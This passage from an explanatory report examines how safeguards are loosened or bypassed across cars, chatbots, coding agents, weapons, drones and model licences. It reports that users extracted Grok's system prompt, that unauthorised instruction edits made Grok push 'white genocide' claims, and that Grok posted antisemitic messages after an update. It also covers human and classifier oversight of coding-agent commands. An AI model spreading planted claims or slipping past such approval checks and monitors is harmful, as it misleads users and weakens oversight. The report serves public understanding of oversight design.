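Another Tesla function suggests FSD to drivers when the car detects that they are drowsy. NHTSA objected that this contradicted Tesla's position that FSD requires an attentive driver at all times. In September 2026, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi criticised the wording of the prompt, which encourages such drivers to "stay focused with FSD" (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). He was responding to an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted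 that year. One owner told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system improved. The videos show that some people sleep at the wheel, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because few people film themselves asleep.

### Chatbot instructions and use policies

The developer of a hosted model can change its behaviour for every user by editing a few sentences. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to display its system prompt. They found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

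Another case began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed Grok's instructions. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add further checks on edits and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

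These edits fall between a bypass and an authorised unlock, because whoever made them could edit Grok's instructions but, by xAI's account, wasn't permitted to make these changes. Neither edit gave users a dangerous capability, but they matter because one person could change what Grok told millions of people. The natural remedy is to require a second person to approve every edit, though that doesn't help when the company approves a bad change. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours after an update that xAI acknowledged as its own.

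A company can also loosen a gate by rewriting its use policy. Until January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It deleted those words on 10 January, and the news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. The new policy still prohibited using the models to develop weapons or harm people. Within a week OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity software, and in December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to counter drones.

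In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, it published new principles that left out this promise. By the end of the year, the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff, though the old principles might also have allowed ordinary office work. The drone maker DJI went further by removing flight limits built into its products.

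| Change | Who noticed | Time from change to notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Mode | A hacker who studied the software | Unknown | An order from NHTSA about a month later |
| Rolling stops | NHTSA took it up with Tesla | Up to 15 months | A recall and a remote fix |
| Looser phone monitoring | An owner | Less than a month | Musk confirmed it |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Users | Hours | xAI reversed it and promised new checks |
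| OpenAI's military ban | A news site | Two days | Work with the Pentagon and Anduril |
| Google's weapons pledge | Reporters | The same day | The new principles stayed in place |

Outsiders quickly noticed changes that altered a public document or answers that millions of people read. Finding a hidden setting in a car took someone with the skill to examine the software. The table probably makes discovery look faster than it usually is, because it leaves out changes that nobody has noticed.

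### Drivers who switch assistance off

Lane systems either warn drivers who are drifting out of their lane or steer the car back. Front crash prevention warns of an imminent collision and, in newer cars, brakes. To measure how many drivers keep these systems on, IIHS has had observers check the settings of cars brought to dealerships for service. This is more reliable than asking drivers, who may misremember or give the answer they think they should.

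| Cars observed | Number with a lane system | Lane system on | Front crash prevention on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hondas, 2015 | 265 | 33% | All but one car |
| Nine makers, 2016 | 983 | 51% | 93% |
| Six makers, 2023 | 2,384 | 87% | 96% |

The 96% comes from only 293 cars, because most makers no longer let drivers turn front crash prevention off permanently. The rise in the use of lane systems is also smaller than it looks, because Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, who ran the 2023 study (*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, 2024), spent twice as long at Mazda and Volvo dealerships as at the others. Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of their sample, and their drivers rarely turn lane systems off. The rate still rose among Fords, Hondas and Volvos when the researchers compared each brand with its own earlier result, while Mazda's was already close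 to 100%. All the cars came from dealerships around Washington, DC, so drivers elsewhere, or those who use independent garages, may behave differently.

Drivers mostly turned lane systems off because they found them annoying. Collision warnings are rare, but a lane warning can sound many times on an ordinary trip, for instance whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that in the 2016 observations, 54% of warning systems that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on, against 46% of those that beeped. By 2023, four of the six makers mainly used vibration or let drivers choose it. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reported that the two makers still relying on sounds and visual alerts had substantially lower rates of systems left on.

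Drivers also seem more likely to leave a system on when it is harder to switch off. In 2016, turning off lane-keeping in the Volvo XC90 took several steps in a menu, and 86% of drivers had left it on. Cox and colleagues found that systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those controlled by a button, after allowing for the brand, the car's age and other factors. But the extra steps make little difference if drivers don't mind a system. Mazda sold cars with both designs, and at least 99% of each had the lane system on.

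MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports a survey of almost 13,500 people in Europe, of whom 30.7% actively switched lane-keeping off and 12.8% did so with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Respondents complained that lane-keeping was imprecise and did little to reduce stress. The 30.7% isn't comparable with the 13% of American cars in which IIHS found the system off, because the survey relied on self-reports and may have counted people who switch lane-keeping off only on winding roads.

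Professional drivers also switch these systems off. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 56% turned lane-keeping off and nearly one in five often switched off assistance systems, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). They know the road well and may trust their own judgement more than other drivers do, and they hear the alerts for many more hours a week.

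### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user by default to approve each action. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interpreted this as growing trust but added that some people may have just adjusted the settings to their liking as they got to know the product, according to The Greek Courier's reproduction of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

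Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They may have switched from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the user has to react in time to stop a destructive command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests to run a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they read proposals that come up rarely and involve a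 real choice.

To test whether people would notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the overall rate may understate how often those people would refuse, but this difference doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily.

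Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of those it let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen a different setting.

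Anthropic collected this evidence itself and benefits from the change, because an agent that stops less often gets more work done. But it announced the change a week in advance, published its data and explained how to choose another setting. Tesla did much less when it relaxed its phone monitoring. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, has described the same problem with approval requests. Gomes and McPeak wrote in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

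### Annoying alarms and factory settings

Both the drivers and the programmers were most likely to switch off a check that often interrupted them over something they considered harmless. In a survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners, IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) found that 87% kept a camera-based attention monitor on for most or all trips, although most reported false alarms. About two-thirds of those who used it thought it made them safer drivers, and 12% of users had been warned when they were about to fall asleep. False alarms alone therefore don't explain why people switch a check off, since they seem willing to tolerate some annoyance from a system they think could save them.

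Default settings matter most when people have no strong feelings about a system. Cox and colleagues also found visual speed warnings switched on in 70% of the cars that had them. Of the 763 cars that could also sound an alarm, only 14% had the sound on. Many of these drivers may never have made a choice, so the low figure may not mean they rejected the noise. One Mazda model left the factory with speed warnings off, according to its manual. Only 22% of Mazdas had the visual warning on and 2% the sound, although nearly all had their lane system on. Honda delivered more than half of the relevant models with the visual warning on, and a much higher share of Hondas than Mazdas had it on. In a separate IIHS survey, more than 60% of drivers said they would keep an audible speed warning on if their car had one.

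People are more likely to turn off a default safeguard that gets in their way. Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they changed the setting, and a large minority changed it. Carmakers can respond by resetting the driver's choice. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* explains that lane-keeping in most modern cars comes back on at the next start, partly so that makers can meet safety rules and keep high crash-test ratings. This raises the share of trips that begin with the system on, though it may also irritate drivers further.

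These rates don't measure how much protection a safeguard gives while it is on. An approval setting does almost nothing if the user approves the agent's requests without reading them. Visual speed warnings may have a similar weakness, because drivers can easily miss them. For safeguards that depend on a person's attention, the share switched on is an upper limit on how often they work.

### The case for letting makers change gates quickly

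Tesla could introduce rolling stops overnight and remove them just as quickly. It planned to start sending out the repair in early February 2022, about two weeks after deciding on the recall, though letters to owners were not due until 28 March. The recall database entry *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022) gives a completion rate of 100%, whereas recalls that require a workshop visit commonly leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired. AI developers also rely on fast updates to reverse a bad edit, as xAI did, or to adjust a filter after release, as Anthropic has done with the classifiers on Claude Fable.

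Requiring a regulator's approval before every change would delay fixes as well as bad changes. The Dutch authority took eighteen months to approve FSD, according to Popa. Reviewing a small fix would take far less time, but even a month's delay would have let cars keep making rolling stops in the meantime.

A better rule would let makers change a gate immediately but require them to publish what they changed and when. Owners would have learned about the looser phone monitoring from Tesla rather than from a reply on X, and NHTSA would have known when Elon Mode first reached customers' cars. Complying would take makers little effort, since they already record their software versions. The rule would be less effective against a company willing to loosen a safeguard publicly, as Tesla was with rolling stops.

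Regulators could go further and require approval only for changes that weaken a safeguard, so that repairs still go out immediately. But it is hard to decide which changes weaken one. A strict regulator might have forbidden replacing a lane warning's loud beep with a gentle vibration, because the vibration is less insistent. Yet that change is probably one of the reasons many more drivers now leave the system on.

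## How is autonomy switched on and off in weapons?

A warship's crew turns on automatic fire because missiles can arrive faster than people can respond. Like drivers who turn off lane-keeping, usually because it annoys them, the crew is authorized to use a control that the designers provided. An automatic weapon can therefore hit the wrong target without anyone having bypassed a lock.

In an engagement, the military term for an attack on a target, a weapon system detects an object, identifies it, selects it as a target and then fires. Software has long handled some of these steps. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic air defence system to the Second World War. On a weapon with several modes, the setting determines which steps require a person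 to act.

| Mode | What the person does | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Chooses the target and fires | Human in the loop |
| Semi-automatic | Approves or rejects a target that the system proposes | Human in the loop |
| Automatic, supervised | Switches the mode on, watches, and can stop an attack | Human on the loop |
| Automatic, unsupervised | Activates or launches the weapon and then has no further part | Human out of the loop |

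A weapon with a human "in the loop" does not fire until an operator approves the shot, while one with a human "on the loop" fires unless an operator stops it.

### Five weapons and their modes

The Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships at close range. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a person normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to automatic when there are too many threats to track. In automatic mode, the gun's computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range that the crew can adjust. There is little time for these checks. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile about a mile away, a distance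 that a typical cruise missile covers in about six seconds.

Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes its four settings in *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, a person carries out each engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets the crew's criteria unless someone intervenes. The word "auto" in a setting's name therefore doesn't show whether the ship will fire by itself. Crews reserve the fully automatic setting for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

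Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, has two modes for engaging targets. In semi-automatic mode the system proposes a target and the crew responds, while in automatic mode it fires without their input (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2004).

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, needs no human approval after the decision to launch it. It circles over an area, looks for radar signals of a type its operators chose beforehand, and dives into the source. A later relative, the Harop, carries a camera and a radio link so that an operator can pick the target and call off the attack.

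The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a gun turret for guarding borders and bases, to warn intruders through a speaker and then shoot without human help. The turret can detect a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, but it can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and then fire by hand. The company kept the supervised and fully automatic modes, but said that all its customers used the password mode.

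Autonomous fire is therefore a dormant capability of every Super aEgis II in service. The password may stop a careless guard, but an army that wanted automatic fire could turn it on by changing a setting, because the customer has the password. DODAAM's assurance also dates from 2015, and the public cannot check which mode a turret is in today.

### How common automatic modes are

Boulanin and Verbruggen found 154 military systems in which software handles at least part of the targeting. They count models, not individual weapons.

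| What the system can do | Models |
|---|---|
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Propose targets, with a person deciding whether to attack | 50 |
| Propose targets, but public sources don't settle whether it can also attack by itself | 31 |
| Find targets for others, with no known weapon of its own | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and rockets. At least 89 countries owned an automatic air defence system. The survey also covers 17 models of active protection system, which shoots down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. All 17 run the whole sequence automatically because nobody could approve a shot in time. Even a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy were the only offensive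 weapons known to choose and attack targets by themselves, although a few guided missiles could also pick targets within an area a person had assigned.

These figures are nine years old, and a count of models would not show the biggest change since then, the growth in the number of units. In 2017, automatic targeting was found mainly in expensive equipment. In July 2025, the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits that let small drones follow a target by themselves.

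Nobody publishes how often crews switch to automatic fire, whereas dealership counts show how many drivers keep lane-keeping on. Accident investigations offer some of the best evidence of what happens when crews do switch.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in two incidents. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first, which happened shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March.

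1. A British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait and began to descend.
2. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The software had classified the Tornado by its flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.
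3. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't try a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules for self-defence and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

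British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly.

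The public accounts conflict on which mode the battery was using. The MIT slides say that both shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. The British summary doesn't name the mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode better. The summary is the stronger source, because the investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. When it calls the battery "autonomous", it means only that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, a human approved the shot, and requiring that approval did not prevent the shootdown.

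Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, injuring nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the US military's investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to Scharre's book, the crew had automatic fire switched on but kept the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. When a track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning for the crew to prepare to fire. Because automatic fire was still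 on, the system launched by itself once the launchers were ready.

If Scharre's account is right, standby was the only setting still preventing the battery from firing on 2 April, and an officer ordered the battery out of standby without meaning to fire. No enemy had interfered with the battery, and each setting made sense by itself, but the combination was dangerous.

The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, an independent advisory committee, to study the incidents. The board called Patriot's record against missiles a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews, but criticised how the crews operated the system. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That design suits a heavy missile attack, when people die if operators hesitate, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles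 and many friendly aircraft. The board also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly and that the batteries had little contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot's engagements in the invasion hit friendly forces. There were two such incidents, so Patriot must have made about eleven engagements, nine of them against real targets. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the same weeks, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. Many of those flights never came near a battery, so the true error rate was higher, but it could still have looked excellent in a test. Because there were so few real missiles to shoot at, even rare errors made up almost one in five engagements.

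John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the army, put much of the blame on how Patriot's designers had divided the work. They had automated whatever they could and left the crew to supervise the rest. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then overruling it within seconds. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argued that a crew needs more expertise to supervise an automatic system than to operate a manual one, and that the army's training, built around routine drills, didn't provide it.

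Manual control can fail in much the same way. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, who were under stress and expected an attack, took it for a fighter descending towards them and decided to fire.

### What US policy requires

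The US Department of Defense regulates these modes through *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a "human in the loop", a phrase Horowitz says the drafters left out intentionally. It instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That standard has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

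Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks qualifies as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

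A weapon with both kinds of mode has to go through the review for autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that it can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or prompts an operator for input if it can't.

The senior review has large exceptions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks don't need it, provided they target equipment rather than people. Horowitz confirms that this exemption covers the Phalanx, and it probably covers most uses of Patriot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The exemption for defensive systems has a reasonable basis, since crews have decades of experience with them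 and ordinary weapons testing still applies. But because of it, the review would probably not have caught the problems behind the 2003 shootdowns.

The directive also allows for dormant capabilities. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review if it has no mode in which the military *intends* it to work autonomously, even if its software could do so. A drone able to choose its own targets could apparently pass as semi-autonomous if the military intended only to let operators choose them. Turning that ability on later would normally require the review, because the directive treats an autonomous version of an existing weapon as new.

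Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must have an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot crew of 2 April needed this kind of information, because the order to make the launchers ready had a consequence that the officer who gave it didn't expect.

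The Department of Defense is stricter about changes after delivery than the car industry, where Tesla could send customers a rolling-stop function without anyone's approval. When the military changes a weapon that has passed its first operational tests, it must test again to make sure the critical safety features still work, and look for any new "operating states", such as a new mode. Testers may have to repeat trials of the whole weapon if the change affects how it moves between states. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption.

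These rules depend on people to carry out the tests. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. The directive is also only department policy, which a later administration can rewrite.

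### The 2026 revisions

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required a review every year after that. Previously, Horowitz explains, the department had to revisit its directives every ten years. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

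The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, though it also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. It says that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. For weapons that run on commercial AI, this would give the government sole authority over such changes.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review a legal requirement. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The bill would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The targeting records would help settle questions like the one about the Tornado. More than twenty years later, the public still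 doesn't know for certain which mode the battery was in.

### Drones that continue without a signal

Jamming in the war in Ukraine has created a different reason to switch autonomy on. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and jamming can cut the video link, often in the last few hundred metres. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works. Software then follows the target's image and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost.

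The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The estimate may reflect the optimism of the people who build and use the software, but even a much smaller gain would give soldiers a strong reason to turn it on.

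Under the American definition, this kind of drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the individual target. But a drone that already has a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles needs little more to choose a vehicle by itself. Depending on the drone, that may take only a changed setting or a software update.

Since 2022, Britain's policy has been that weapons are unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each strike.

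### Does the switch amount to control?

Horowitz argues that an informed human decision before the use of force is what matters, and that switching modes is such a decision. When a Phalanx fires automatically, a commander has already authorised its use to protect the ship, and an operator has decided that the situation calls for the automatic mode. Both are accountable. He adds that talk of a "loop" suggests continuous supervision, which ordinary weapons don't have either. Once a pilot launches a radar-guided missile, for example, nobody may be able to call it back.

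This argument works well for the Phalanx because the person who switches it on can predict fairly accurately what will happen. The gun covers a small area for a short time, and hardly anything but a missile flies straight at a warship that fast. Even so, in 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, operating in an automatic mode, fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released and hit the Missouri with four rounds.

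The argument is weaker for Patriot in 2003. The crews couldn't foresee which objects the software would classify as missiles, because its criteria were so broad and their view of the airspace was so poor. Choosing a mode involves little judgment if the person doesn't know what the weapon will treat as a target. Better criteria and working communications would probably have protected the Tornado's crew better than another approval button.

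Critics of mode switches also point to time pressure. An operator who has a minute to decide, and whose training stresses speed, will usually approve what the system proposes. Anthropic found that programmers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already handled. A semi-automatic mode can then become automatic in practice without any change to the setting. Hawley and the Defense Science Board proposed training and equipping crews to disagree with the system, but that is expensive and can't help when an engagement lasts only a few seconds.

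Jamming is a harder problem for Horowitz's position because it lets the enemy influence which mode a commander chooses. If remote control stops working, the commander can fly fewer missions or let the weapons act by themselves. Horowitz accepts this and considers it a reason to develop autonomous weapons, since US forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. One of his examples is a future missile that looks for its own target after launch and can't be overruled. The Senate committee's draft would require a way to intervene or end an attack, so such a missile might be unlawful unless something like a self-destruct timer meets that requirement.

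Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. When Israel's Trophy, an active protection system, is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the link fails. A Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance continues to its target. Shutting down is safer for bystanders, but if attack drones did so, the enemy could stop them with a jammer, so the rule would be difficult to keep in a long war.

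## Do licences, contracts and export limits restrain use?

A Patriot crew choosing between modes belongs to the army that owns the weapon, but other limits come from suppliers. A government that shares weapons with an ally, a company that sells drones to the public or a developer that licenses a language model may want to restrict what the user does. Some build the restriction into the hardware or software, while others write it into a licence or contract and rely on the user to comply.

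### Code locks on nuclear weapons

The strictest known example of a built-in limit is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that it has to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or coerced American troops, and allies. Allies were the original reason for the lock. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and at some bases little more than a single American sentry prevented an allied pilot from taking an American bomb. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962.

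According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule, and two people have to enter different codes at nearly the same time to arm a nuclear weapon, so nobody can do it alone. Later permissive action links (PALs) also allow only a few wrong attempts. If a lock with a six-digit code disables the weapon after five wrong guesses, a thief has a one in 200,000 chance of guessing the code.

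The position of the lock matters as much as the code. A thief could cut a padlock off the casing, so designers put the PAL deep inside, where reaching it means dismantling parts the weapon needs. Bellovin quotes one designer who compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Some newer PALs also encrypt the settings required for a proper detonation. Without the code, such a weapon is missing information it needs, so the capability is partly absent rather than just locked.

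A PAL delays a capable state but may not stop it permanently. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine while Moscow kept the codes. Some analysts thought Ukrainian engineers could have worked around the locks within a year or two, but this was never tested because Ukraine had given up the warheads by 1996.

Code locks also depend on how seriously the people who hold the codes take them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, because commanders feared that real codes would slow a launch in wartime. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Blair had worked in the launch centres, while the Air Force had the records but also a motive to deny the story. No public document settles the dispute. It concerns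 a launch lock on the missile, not the PAL, which is a related lock inside the warhead. If Blair was right, the people entitled to the code had made the lock almost effortless to open without altering its mechanism.

### The altered HIMARS launchers

In 2022 the United States wanted Ukraine to have HIMARS, an accurate truck-mounted rocket launcher, but not ATACMS, the longest-range missile it can fire. HIMARS normally fires guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres, while ATACMS can reach up to 300. Trevithick (2022), in *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon had secretly modified Ukraine's launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS. According to DW, an unnamed US official said the reason was the risk of escalation with Russia.

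The modification to the launchers was a second barrier, because Ukraine had no ATACMS at the time and other countries that own American missiles need US permission to pass them on. Nobody can therefore tell how well the modification would have held up against Ukrainian engineers, who never had a missile to test it with. The military analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the United States could reverse the change if it wanted to.

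American policy changed within a year, and Ukraine fired its first ATACMS, a shorter-range version, in October 2023. At least some of its launchers could therefore fire the missile by then. ABC News' *Ukraine uses long-range missiles secretly provided by US to hit Russian-held areas* reported that President Biden sent the long-range version in 2024 on the condition that Ukraine use it only inside its own territory. Ukraine appears to have complied until November 2024, when Biden lifted the condition and Ukraine fired at targets in Russia within days.

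During those months a promise restrained Ukraine, as altered hardware had before. Ukraine had a lot to gain from hitting airfields in Russia, but everyone would have seen a strike, and Washington could have stopped the next delivery.

### DJI's flight limits

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, sells to the public and has much less control over its customers. According to Fortune (2015), its geofence compared the drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and stopped the drone from entering them. DJI's software also limits altitude, normally to 500 metres. Both limits were meant for hobbyists who might stray into the path of an aircraft.

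Soldiers in the Ukraine war had strong reasons to remove the flight limits on DJI drones. Both armies use the drones to find targets and drop grenades, and troops fighting over an airport can't use a drone that is blocked from flying near it. Russian programmers distributed altered firmware that removes the limits. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but drones kept arriving through resellers in other countries. Nobody has published a reliable count of the altered drones.

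In the United States, DJI itself removed the lock that kept its drones out of no-fly zones. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its apps would show official government data instead of the company's own map, and that no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", which a pilot can enter after seeing a warning. Newsshooter reports that DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier, and quotes the company's statement that the system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool". That description is hard to reconcile with a system that stopped drones from entering restricted airspace.

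Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now need their own defences against drones. DJI replied that the authorities had the tools to enforce the existing rules. The company had in effect replaced a technical block with the threat of a penalty. Most drones in the United States must broadcast their identity and position, which helps the police find a pilot who breaks the law.

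A few days before the change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The geofence was still in use, and the drone pilot's lawyers said their client had relied on it and it had failed, so the collision isn't evidence against the new policy. It does illustrate a weakness of penalties, because by the time the drone pilot pleaded guilty, the fire service had already lost the use of the plane for several days.

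### Licences on open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model gives up even more control than DJI, because it can't send an update to copies that other people hold. It can still attach a licence. Meta's policy for its Llama models, for example, forbids their use for warfare, espionage and other military purposes, though it now makes an exception for the United States and some allies.

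In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a model that answers military questions. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. When reporters asked about it that November, Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Meta could not take the model back and had little prospect of suing the Chinese army. The practical harm was probably small, since Chinese companies had good open-weight models of their own by then and nothing in the paper showed that soldiers were using ChatBIT.

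Days later, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Until then, Llama's licence had probably restrained companies such as Lockheed Martin, which employ lawyers and have contracts to protect, more than it restrained researchers working for the Chinese military.

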